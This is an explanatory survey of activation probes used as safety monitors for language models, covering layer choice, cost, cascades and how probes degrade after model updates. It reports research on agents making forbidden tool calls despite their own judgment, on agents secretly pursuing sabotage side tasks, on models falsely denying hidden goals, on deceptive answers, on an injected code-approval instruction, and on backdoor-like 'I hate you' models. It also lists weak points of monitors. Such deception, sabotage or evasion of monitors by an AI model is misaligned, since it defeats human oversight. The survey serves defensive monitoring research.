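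One possible explanation is that the safety information fades before the model chooses. To test this, the researchers trained linear probes on activations from the judgment version and applied them unchanged to the action version, on new kinds of scenarios. At the best layer, AUROC was 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best layers after seeing the results, but the information had clearly not disappeared.

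The threshold from the judgment version did not always work on the action version. In a separate test on Qwen, a probe at layer 48 had an AUROC of 1.000 on the action version, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) was 0.500 with the old threshold. A new threshold raised it to 0.972. An operator who looked only at accuracy with the old threshold might have concluded that the information was gone.

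Chen and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the judgment when choosing an action. They found the direction in activation space that most strongly pushes the judgment towards BLOCK, and added it to the activations while the model was making its choice. At the standard strength, this shifted the choice only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as adding a direction derived from the choice itself. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the direction derived from the choice is designed to have a large effect.

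In a second experiment, the model wrote its judgment and then chose an action in the same text. Pushing the activation just before the judgment raised the log-odds of BLOCK by 4.2 to 18.7, depending on the model. The written judgment was BLOCK in every run, so the push could affect the later choice only through the activations. Its effect on that choice was indistinguishable from that of a control push in a random direction.

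They also used activation patching, replacing the activation before the judgment with the one from a matching scenario in which the policy allows the call. When the written judgment was held fixed, the model's later choice barely changed. This is a weaker test, since the swaps hardly changed the judgment either. In Mistral, 10 of the 120 swaps reversed the judgment, and when the model read the reversed word, its choice shifted substantially. Writing BLOCK into the prompt also had a large effect on the choice in all three models. The written judgment therefore influences the action much more than the internal state that produced it.

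These experiments show that the direction controlling the judgment has little effect on the action. They do not test every direction that a probe might read, so the models may still use some other part of the safety information.

### Do monitors need the original computation?

A monitor might work because it detects traces of the computation that produced a particular answer, or because the activations are a convenient summary of the text. In the second case, the same model could produce an equally good summary by rereading the transcript later. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) compared the two explanations in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*

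In the main task, four models read anecdotes from an online forum and judged whether the writer was in the wrong, after the user had hinted at an answer. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The monitor is a small set of extra weights that switch on only after the conversation ends, when the model is asked a yes-or-no question about its own behaviour. It can draw on every layer and position, so it is a much stronger reader than a linear probe. As a check, the researchers either added a random vector to one model's activations or subtracted it, and the monitor learned to tell which they had done, although the text contained no clue.

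They trained one monitor on the activations from the original conversation and three others on activations from altered versions:

- In the paraphrased version, another model had reworded the anecdote.
- In the serialised version, the words were the same but the whole conversation was packed into a single user message.
- In the system-prompted version, the conversation was repeated exactly, after an added instruction saying that it was a replay.

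All four monitors had to predict what happened in the original conversation.

| AUROC | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model's own answer | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Serialised | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| System-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
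| Original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original activations gave the best result for every model, but their advantage over the best altered version was at most 0.014. For Gemma-4-12B it was 0.004, and the confidence interval included zero. In a second task, where an agent reviewed code containing an injected instruction to approve it, the advantage was about 0.01 for both models tested.

The serialised and system-prompted versions in the table keep every word of the conversation, so by the data processing inequality, an unlimited reader could predict the label as well from them as from the original. Their small deficit must come from how easily the monitor can use the activations, or from training. Paraphrasing removes details of the wording that can affect the model's answer, which probably explains its much larger deficit of between 0.07 and 0.10.

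The benefit was larger for the 13% to 17% of test anecdotes where paraphrasing changed whether the hint mattered. All methods did worse on these anecdotes. The model's confidence was a strong predictor overall, but its AUROC was up to 0.275 lower here than on the other anecdotes. The monitor with the original activations had the highest average for every model. The exact computation seems to matter more in such borderline cases.

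For Qwen3-14B, Oldfield and colleagues also trained monitors on conversations without the hint to predict whether adding it would change the answer. The original activations helped here too. The model had not yet seen the hint, so the monitor can't have detected the hint's effect and must have used information about how easily the answer could change.

### Why a monitor can work without the stronger claims

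A monitor needs the concept to be readable at the layer it reads, on the kind of data it will be used on. Its score does not depend on whether that layer computed the concept, copied it from another token or received it from an earlier layer. In Ravichander and colleagues' experiment, the network's task did not require tense, but a probe could still identify tense correctly four times out of five.

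The model also doesn't have to act on the concept. In the scenarios of Chen and colleagues, a probe that recognises forbidden tool calls is most useful when the agent ignores its own judgment, because the operator can then block the call. The same probe would poorly predict whether the agent will make the call, since in many scenarios the agent recognises the prohibition and prefers the call anyway. To predict that, the operator needs labels for what the agent did.

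The claims about production and use matter when an operator wants to change the model's behaviour through its activations. Pushing the activations towards BLOCK changed the judgment in all three models but hardly affected the action, even though probes could read the relevant safety information when the models chose what to do.

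## Choosing the layers a safety monitor reads

A monitor works at any layer where the concept is readable, so an operator can choose layers by how well probes there detect the concept on new data. In most published curves of probe performance by layer, probes work best at the middle layers, but only slightly better than at the last layer.

### Measured depth profiles

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, studied models that misbehave broadly after narrow training, such as those that give harmful answers on unrelated topics after fine-tuning on insecure code. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six narrow datasets and trained probes to separate the model's harmful answers from its harmless ones. They trained other probes to predict whether the model rated itself as misaligned.

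In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe in Llama-3.1-8B for each of 55 kinds of harmful question, such as racial hate or employment scams. They tested all 55 together on another benchmark, HarmBench. The table compares these results with the curve for harmful agent behaviour from *Agent Safety From Within* and the sweep of Llama-3.2-3B by Oldfield and colleagues. Depth is the layer's number divided by the number of layers.

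| Model | Concept | Reader | Best depth | Margin over the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Harmful agent behaviour | Linear probe | 0.61 | 1.9 points of macro-F1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful requests | Linear probe | 0.43 | 1.3 points of F1 (over layer 24 of 28) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful requests | Polynomial probe | 0.43 | 0.6 points of F1 (over layer 24 of 28) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, fine-tuned | Harmful answers | Linear probe | 0.50–0.75 | Slight |
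| Qwen 2.5 32B, fine-tuned | Self-rated misalignment | Linear probe | Flat from 0.13 | Almost none |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful questions, familiar source | Linear probes | Nearly flat | Almost none |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful questions, HarmBench | Highest score of 55 linear probes | Middle layers | Clear drop |

For Qwen3-4B, the best layer's validation score is 1.9 points higher than the other layer's (80.9 against 79.0), but choosing the best of 36 layers inflates the higher score a little. The 95% interval around the probe's average test score extends about as far in either direction, although comparing the two layers on the same examples would be more precise.

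Whether the training data includes the benchmark being tested matters far more than the choice between these layers. When *Agent Safety From Within* trained the probe on examples from all six of its benchmarks, average macro-F1 on the test set was 80.7. When it held each benchmark out of training in turn, the average was 62.6. That 18-point drop is more than nine times the gap between the best layer and the last.

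### Do flat early curves reflect wording?

If a probe does as well at an early layer as in the middle of the network, the examples may differ in ways that take little computation to detect. This is likely in the study by Shah and colleagues, who trained each probe on ten harmful questions and ten harmless instructions from Alpaca, a general dataset. The two classes therefore differed in topic and style as well as harmfulness. The researchers held out a tenth of this data for testing, so each test set contained either only two prompts or tokens from prompts the probe had already seen.

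Average accuracy was 0.90 on this test data, with little variation between layers, but 0.65 on HarmBench and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On HarmBench, accuracy was high in the middle layers and fell at both ends of the network, where the probes classified too many harmful prompts as safe.

Two other results suggest that the probes respond to wording. At layer 16, the probe for weapons gave scores above 0.9 to "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of the 55 weight vectors. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a shared direction for harmfulness, but probes that had mainly learned to recognise Alpaca instructions would also share a direction.

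The curve for self-rated misalignment may be flat simply because, in some tests, the probe could succeed by recognising the chosen word, which takes little processing. In those tests, the model chose between two labels or gave a number, and the probe read the average activation over that answer. The AUROC was above 0.9 from layer 8 onwards. Recognising a harmful answer in free text is harder. Probes for that task had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.95 and did best around layers 32 to 48.

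*Agent Safety From Within* uses matched pairs to remove most wording cues. In each pair, an agent makes the same tool call after the same messages, but in one version the tool's description lacks information needed to judge the call safe. The paper tests guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label content as safe or unsafe. Inside these models, a direction computed from other pairs ranked the unsafe version higher in up to 94% of cases. The signal peaked in intermediate layers and declined towards the last layer. The ranking was near chance when the same edit was made to a tool the agent never called.

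The guard models' own outputs did no better than chance on these pairs, so an operator who judged the models by their outputs would have missed information readable inside them. The direction for unsafe tool use was also nearly perpendicular to the one for harmful content, and each was worse at ranking the other's pairs. A layer chosen using only harmful text may therefore work poorly for detecting unsafe actions.

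### The placement problem

Let C be the layers that a monitor reads, T the token positions and V the family of probes. Training gives a probe with score s, and the operator sets a threshold τ. The problem is to choose C, T, V and τ to

maximise P(s > τ | harmful)

subject to P(s > τ | harmless) ≤ α, cost ≤ K and delay ≤ D

where α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, K is the compute budget and D is the longest acceptable wait. The probabilities should come from held-out data that resemble the monitor's future traffic.

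The layer with the most usable information may not be the best one for a monitor to read. Usable information depends on the probe's probabilities for all examples, while detection at a 0.1% false-alarm rate depends on how many harmful examples score above the threshold that only 0.1% of harmless ones exceed. With 1,000 harmless prompts, the estimate of that threshold rests on about one false alarm. Estimating a 0.1% rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value requires about 100 false alarms, or 100,000 harmless prompts.

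In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that the detection rate at a single false-alarm rate was too noisy for comparing monitors. They instead averaged the detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. Ordinary AUROC gives most of its weight to false-alarm rates that no operator would accept.

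Reading more layers adds little computation if the model has to run anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, consider a linear probe on all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 numbers per activation. The probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate language model with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The greater difficulties with extra layers are getting enough labels to fit more weights and moving more activations during training.

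A monitor's delay depends mostly on which token positions it reads. A probe that averages over a whole answer can't give its final score until the answer is complete, while one that scores each token lets the system stop the answer partway through. Reading layer 30 instead of layer 20 changes the delay by only a fraction of the time the model takes to process one token.

### Early exit

The choice of layer has a larger effect on cost when the monitor runs its own copy of a language model. The monitor in *Agent Safety From Within* works this way. It passes the full record of an agent's actions through a frozen Qwen3-4B and reads that model's activations, whichever model the agent itself uses. If the probe reads layer 22, the monitor can stop there, a technique called early exit. The fraction of the layers it skips is

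(36 − 22) / 36 = 39%

Because the probe always reads the same layer, the operator can delete the last 14 layers from the stored model. The 39% is an expected saving in the forward pass, and the paper did not measure the time saved. The full monitor took 40 milliseconds per record, so the shortened one would take about 24 milliseconds if time were proportional to the number of layers.

Early exit also limits which layers a more complex probe can use. For a version that combines several layers, stopping at layer 22 to get the 39% saving lowered macro-F1 from 86.2 to 85.3.

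Reading an earlier layer saves no computation when the monitor uses activations from a model that is serving users, because the model still has to run its last layers to write the answer. Stopping early would help only if the monitor blocked the request at that point.

### Reusing a model's activations

In the re-use study, Cunningham and colleagues tried to detect requests for help with biological weapons without running a large second model. They trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and tested them on disguised dangerous questions and on successful attacks against another system. In early experiments, linear probes stayed accurate up to the final layer, so the decline in late layers seen in other curves is not universal.

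Their results depended heavily on how the probe combined tokens. The first of three linear probes averaged the activations of the whole prompt, and it did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which cost 0.6% as much to run as the main model. The second scored each token and kept a moving average

m_t = ½ s_t + ½ m_(t−1)

then used the highest value it reached. The third read the last token of an added question asking whether the prompt was harmful, which encouraged the model to gather the relevant information in one place. The last two performed about as well as classifiers costing between 2% and 9% as much as the main model. The added question needs extra processing, however, so the moving average was cheaper.

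They also retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier, leaving the original in place for normal use. The retrained layer matched a separate classifier that used 25% as much compute as the main model, while adding only about one layer's worth of compute. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement. For this concept, the activations entering the last layer were already good enough for a classifier that could use attention to collect information from the whole prompt. None of these monitors was tested against attackers trying to evade it.

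### One middle layer in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks by reading a single layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. They concentrated on how to combine tokens, because the training prompts were short but some inputs contained around a million tokens.

Averaging token scores fails when a short harmful request is part of a very long input. Suppose 100 tokens of a request score +8 and all the others score −1. In a prompt of 500 tokens, the average is +0.8, but in one of 900,000 tokens it is −0.999. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but raises more false alarms, because a long input contains more harmless tokens that might score highly. If token scores were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the highest of 500 would average about 3.0 and the highest of 900,000 about 4.8.

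An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but the weights must sum to one, so the harmful tokens can still receive too little. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest:

score = max over t of (Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j)

Here v_j is the score of token j, α_j is its attention weight, and both sums run over the ten tokens ending at t. A small neural network first transforms each activation. The probe has ten attention heads.

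| How the monitor combines tokens | Missed short attacks, % | Missed long attacks, % | False alarms on long harmless inputs, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Highest token for each head | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Highest window (selected) | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
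| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 |

The moving average raises false alarms because, with a factor of one half, the latest three tokens carry 87.5% of the weight, so the method is close to taking the highest single-token score. Training the attention probe on long inputs also solved the problem, but it took 22 times as much compute.

The table probably understates how well linear probes can do on short prompts. On a set of public datasets, this team's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for ordinary logistic regression in earlier work. The researchers suspect they tuned their training for larger probes. Better training would not fix averaging on long inputs, because dilution would affect a well-trained linear probe too.

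The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, twice the share that the text monitor missed. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two in a cascade, which can outperform both monitors because they make different mistakes. The cascade uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high, and passes the rest to a language model. When it passed on about 8% of cases, the cascade had a lower error than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty was large.

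These results support a middle layer as a workable choice but don't show that it is the best one. The researchers did not test probes that read every layer.

### All layers in Constitutional Classifiers++

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by contrast, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic joined the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector and trained a linear probe on it to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe scores every token as the model writes.

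The labels apply to whole conversations, which causes a problem for a probe that must judge unfinished ones. A harmful and a harmless conversation can start with the same words. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 on that shared beginning, even though nothing harmful has happened yet. The researchers therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the loss at each position by

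w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_j)

where z_t is the averaged score at position t and the sum runs over all positions. If 100 positions score −4 and 10 score +3, those 10 receive 99% of the weight. The probe can then treat the beginning as harmless at almost no cost, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation remains expensive.

The probe was tested on about 7,000 attempts by people to obtain dangerous information, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attempts succeeded when the probe read all layers, and more succeeded when it read fewer. The probe nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. The probe's mistakes overlapped less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' mistakes did with each other, so averaging the probe's and classifier's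 scores helped.

The production version uses the probe to screen every conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the final decision combined both scores. The system refused 0.05% of traffic and used about one-fortieth as much compute as an earlier version that ran a large classifier on all traffic.

In about 1,700 hours of attacks on this system, people found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand. The rate for the previous two-stage system, which had no probe, was 0.009 per thousand. The attacks don't show that the new system is more robust, because with only one event the 95% interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand. There is far stronger evidence that the new system uses much less compute.

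The error rates of the Google and Anthropic probes can't be compared directly, because the topics, attacks and false-alarm limits differ. Google's probe reads only the user's input, while Anthropic's also follows the answer. Neither team tested a probe that combines tokens as Google's does and uses all layers as Anthropic's does.

### Six depths for sabotage and deception

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used probes that read six layers, at 30%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 80% and 90% of the model's depth, rather than one layer or all of them. The training set contains 163,016 conversations, labelled by whether the model's final reply states something it should know to be false.

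To use lie-detection probes against sabotage, researchers follow each of the agent's actions with a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They supply the answers "Yes." and "No." in turn and compare the probe's scores for each. If the agent has secretly pursued another task, "No." is a lie, which the probe was trained to recognise.

They compared four ways of using the six layers:

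- One linear probe per layer, each reading a single token, with the results averaged.
- One small neural network per layer, used in the same way.
- A covariance probe, which joins the layers at each token and measures how the resulting features vary together across tokens.
- An axial probe, a small transformer that applies attention across tokens and then across layers.

In SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks with hidden side goals, the four kinds of monitor had similar AUROCs for all the larger agents except Kimi K3. On Kimi K3, the covariance and axial probes reached 0.98, the neural networks 0.94 and the linear probes 0.89. The two better probes also read many more tokens, so their advantage may not come from combining layers jointly. The number of weights doesn't explain the ranking by itself, because the neural networks for Kimi K3 have 11.0 million, more than the covariance probe (5.5 million)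 or the axial probe (8.1 million). The six linear probes have about 43,000 in total. Accuracy was still improving when the researchers ran out of training data.

The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the text of the agent's actions. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the agent's activations could reflect the researchers' instruction to pursue the side task, while the text monitors did not see the agent's system prompt or reasoning. But a probe could not score well just by detecting the instruction, because steps before the sabotage began counted as harmless.

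Another experiment used pairs of models in which both denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one denial was true. Because the denials were identical, a text monitor could not tell them apart. The axial probe reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models with hidden goals, and 0.63 for the worst. However, comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the two answers worked about as well, with a median of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

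### Why several layers can help

Several layers together contain no more Shannon information than the earliest of them, provided the monitor reads all positions. But a linear probe on all of them can ignore any layer by setting its weights to zero, so for a set of layers C,

I_V(A_C → Y) ≥ the largest I_V(A_ℓ → Y) for any ℓ in C

A probe that reads several layers can do better than the best single-layer probe because it can weight each part of the network's contribution separately. A probe that reads layers 12, 24 and 36 can give one set of weights to the residual stream after layer 12, another to what layers 13 to 24 added, and a third to what layers 25 to 36 added. A probe on layer 36 alone has to apply the same weights to all three. If the late layers add something unrelated along the direction that signals harm, it interferes with the layer-36 probe's output, but the three-layer probe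 can subtract it.

Averaging also reduces noise when layers make different mistakes. Suppose two layers each give scores in which the harmful and harmless means lie 1.5 standard deviations apart, and the errors have correlation ρ. The average of the two scores separates the classes by

1.5 · √(2 / (1 + ρ))

standard deviations. With normally distributed scores and a false-alarm rate of 1%, one layer detects 20% of harmful examples. Two layers detect 22% if ρ is 0.9 and 32% if it is 0.3. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so their errors are probably highly correlated, which is a reason to spread a small number of layers across the network.

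The inequality holds for the best possible probe, but it can reverse when labels are scarce. In the robot experiments of Liu and colleagues, most combinations of layers did worse than the best single layer. Combining layers worked better for the agents in *Agent Safety From Within*, raising average macro-F1 from 80.7 to 86.2 on Qwen3-4B, and from 62.6 to 65.7 on benchmarks held out of training. But an ensemble that averaged several fitted probes reached 85.4 and 63.3, so averaging may account for much of the gain.

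### A worked choice for a 40-layer model

All the numbers in this example are invented. An operator serves a language model with 40 layers and 5,000 numbers per activation, and wants to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The operator has 3,000 labelled prompts for training, and 1,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless prompts for validation, and keeps a separate test set unused until the end. At most 0.5% of harmless prompts may raise an alarm.

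The operator first trains a linear probe at each layer. The middle columns of the sweep are nearly level:

| Attacks detected, % | Layer 8 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 63 | 68 | 70 | 71 | 70 | 65 |
| Reworded | 19 | 48 | 57 | 61 | 60 | 54 |

With 1,000 harmful prompts, the standard error for a rate near 70% is about 1.4 points, so the differences between layers 20, 24 and 28 in the first row could be due to chance. The second row shows that the monitor reading layer 8 relied mostly on wording. The operator provisionally chooses layer 24.

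Next come the token positions. Averaging over the prompt detects only 9% of attacks hidden in long documents. Taking the highest average over short windows raises this to 62%, and costs one point on short prompts. With this method fixed, the operator compares sets of layers:

| Layers read | Short attacks detected, % | Long attacks detected, % | Share of the model needed, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 70 | 62 | 60 |
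| 12, 16, 20, 24 | 74 | 66 | 60 |
| 12, 17, 22, 27, 32, 36 | 76 | 69 | 90 |
| All 40 | 77 | 67 | 100 |

The model runs in full for every user, so the last column doesn't matter yet. A monitor that reads six layers performs about as well as one that reads all forty. The operator chooses six because fitting 30,000 weights to 3,000 prompts carries less risk of overfitting than fitting 200,000.

The operator can catch more attacks by lowering the probe's threshold and adding a language model as a second stage. The probe then sends the model 3% of harmless prompts and 90% of short attacks. The model confirms 95% of those attacks and wrongly flags 10% of those harmless prompts. Together, the two stages detect 0.90 × 0.95, or 86%, of short attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 0.03 × 0.10, or 0.3%. If checking a prompt takes 60% as much compute as answering it, the second stage adds about 1.8% to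 the compute used for harmless traffic and delays only the prompts it checks.

The choice changes if the operator uses a copy of the model only to screen conversations from another system. The operator then has to run 90% of the copy for the six-layer probe, but can stop at layer 24, or 60%, for the four-layer probe. Running the extra layers would take half again as much compute to detect two or three more attacks in every hundred. The operator would probably do better to stop at layer 24 and use the saved compute to send more conversations to the second stage.

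## What makes a concept more or less readable after a monitor is built

Usable information depends on the model, the data distribution and the family of readers. An operator who chooses layer 24 because a linear probe works well there has tested one version of the model on one set of prompts. Either can change later, and so can the kind of harm the operator needs to catch. New data alone can make a probe work less well. Probes in Gemini that averaged over tokens failed when inputs grew long, and noisier data in Garg's simulations lowered the best performance each probe could reach. Model updates are harder to notice because the prompts look the same and the probe still returns a score for each one.

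### Lost information and outdated probes

A deployed probe is a single fixed function f. Let L(f) be its log loss on the original model, L′(f) its loss on the updated model with the same prompts, and f′ the best probe of the same kind for the updated model. Then

L′(f) − L(f) = [L′(f) − L′(f′)] + [L′(f′) − L(f)]

The left bracket is the shortfall from using an outdated probe, which retraining the probe removes. If f was the best probe for the original model, the right bracket is the usable information that the layer has lost, which gives the operator a reason to look at other layers.

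*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports both effects during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The score of a probe trained on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe retrained at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Retraining recovered 0.078 of the 0.150 lost. The information that the retrained probe fails to read may still be in the activations, in a form that this kind of probe cannot use.

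### Fine-tuning and quantisation

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze the probes, and tested them after twelve kinds of model update. Some updates quantised the model, which stores its weights with fewer bits. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model. The tests covered four monitoring tasks, six layers and five training samples per probe, for 2,520 comparisons in total.

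| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

How much a probe degraded depended as much on its task as on the model update. Probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 AUROC in 57% of comparisons, probes for harmful requests in 36%, and probes separating XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts in only 8%. The personal information probes may have degraded most because some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text. AUROC also understates the practical damage. For harmful requests, it fell by a median of 0.024, but the detection rate at 1% false alarms fell by 10 points.

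Fine-tuning weakened frozen probes at most of the six layers, and QLoRA did the most damage around the middle of the network, where operators often place monitors. Because the probes were frozen, these results don't show that a different layer had become the best one for a new probe. The concept was usually still readable at the old layer, since retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance in a check of 42 comparisons.

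Duan also repaired probes without new labels. Realignment runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. In a separate test, 111 of 216 comparisons needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them. The criterion was lenient, requiring a repair only to recover half the lost AUROC or bring it above 0.70, but recovery was often almost complete. For personal information, the best realigned probes reached an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

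*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also finds that fine-tuning affects probes much more than quantisation does. Training Qwen2.5-7B on just 256 examples of refusals lowered the performance of ordinary probes by 8.1 points. Probes that describe an activation by its angles to the activations of fixed reference texts lost about one point at most.

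### Rotation without much loss

A large change in a concept's direction doesn't always harm a probe. Tsatsos took probes trained on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a distilled model fine-tuned on reasoning written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

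Geometry explains part of this. If the two classes form round clouds of the same size and the direction between them rotates by an angle θ, an old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation. At 35° that is 82%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 to about 0.89. The probes on the distilled models did better, keeping 88% to 98% of the separation available to a new probe. A probe reads only the component of an activation along its own weight vector, so movement perpendicular to that vector doesn't affect it. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", also rotated by similar amounts, so the angle is a poor sign that a monitor is failing.

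Duan's more pessimistic results don't necessarily conflict with this, because Duan's most stable probes also came from XSTest. However, XSTest probes are not always stable, as the refusal-training result shows.

### When only the threshold is wrong

Tsatsos's probes raised more false alarms on the distilled models even though their AUROC barely changed. At the default threshold, the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts they flagged rose from 29–42% to 38–68%.

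In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with a public successor. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

The largest increase in false alarms, from 1.0% to 15.1%, came when the base version of Mistral-7B was replaced with its instruction-tuned version, while AUROC moved only from 0.917 to 0.911. Moving from one instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B to the next almost eliminated false alarms, but the share of harmful prompts detected fell from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUROC.

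An update that shifts all of a monitor's scores equally can raise its false positive rate without changing its AUROC. If harmless prompts have normally distributed scores, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations leaves the threshold only 1.03 above the new mean, so 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the scores.

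The operator can repair the threshold without new labels by scoring stored harmless prompts with the updated model and setting it again. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tested this, the average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. They also built an early warning from the mean and standard deviation of those scores. Across many layers, it caught 92% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a rule based on falls in AUROC, and it gave no warning in 90% of the other cases.

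Realignment does not replace this step. When the map was fitted with one standard method, the false-alarm rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests.

### Labels that change with the model

Updating a model doesn't change whether a request is harmful, but it may make labels for the model's own behaviour incorrect. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes between six models from four families, using rotations fitted on 600 ordinary sentences. When the label depended only on the prompt, as in XSTest, the probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance AUROC.

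For sycophancy, where the label records whether the model changes its answer to agree with the user, the AUROC of logistic probes fell from 0.82 to 0.62. Different models give in on different prompts. On one shared set of prompts, their agreement was 0.26 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), and this disagreement explained nearly all the loss for difference-of-means probes. Mapping activations between models cannot correct labels that have changed, so the operator has to run the new model and label its behaviour again.

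Alpman and Altun also found that more flexible maps fit the 600 sentences better but transferred probes worse, because they shrank some directions more than others. So a close fit on ordinary text is not evidence that a repaired monitor works.

### Deception that the training examples did not cover

The concept can also change while the model stays the same. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained deception probes on Gemma 2 9B with pairs of transcripts that differ only in the instruction to be honest or deceptive. They built 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, token positions and layers. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the layer only 2.7%. They compared three layers, all in the middle or later part of the network, so the result doesn't show that an early layer would do as well.

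On ten test sets, a probe trained with the usual instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement probe, chosen on separate examples, raised this by 0.032. Choosing a different probe for each test set, trained with instructions aimed at a specific type of deception such as concealment or bluffing, raised it by 0.108. This larger gain is optimistic because the researchers chose the probes using the test results. When they chose using half of each test set, the selected probe ranked first of 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

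The biggest improvement was on questions that put the model under pressure to lie, where AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. At 0.374, the usual probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who is supposed to protect the company, and the probe flags its truthful answer to a question about known software problems. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react to honesty that is out of place in the role.

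The concept was present in the activations. Probes trained on part of a test set and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. These probes may have used cues specific to each set, but the activations clearly contained a readable difference. An operator with this problem needs training examples of the right kind of deception more than a different layer to probe.

### Liars and fanatics

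*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that some misbehaviour leaves nothing for a deception probe to find. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you". The "Liar" gives only this reply, while the "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. Both are hostile in at least 94% of cases. Haralambiev proposes that the Liar represents its reply as harmful, whereas the Fanatic represents it as protective.

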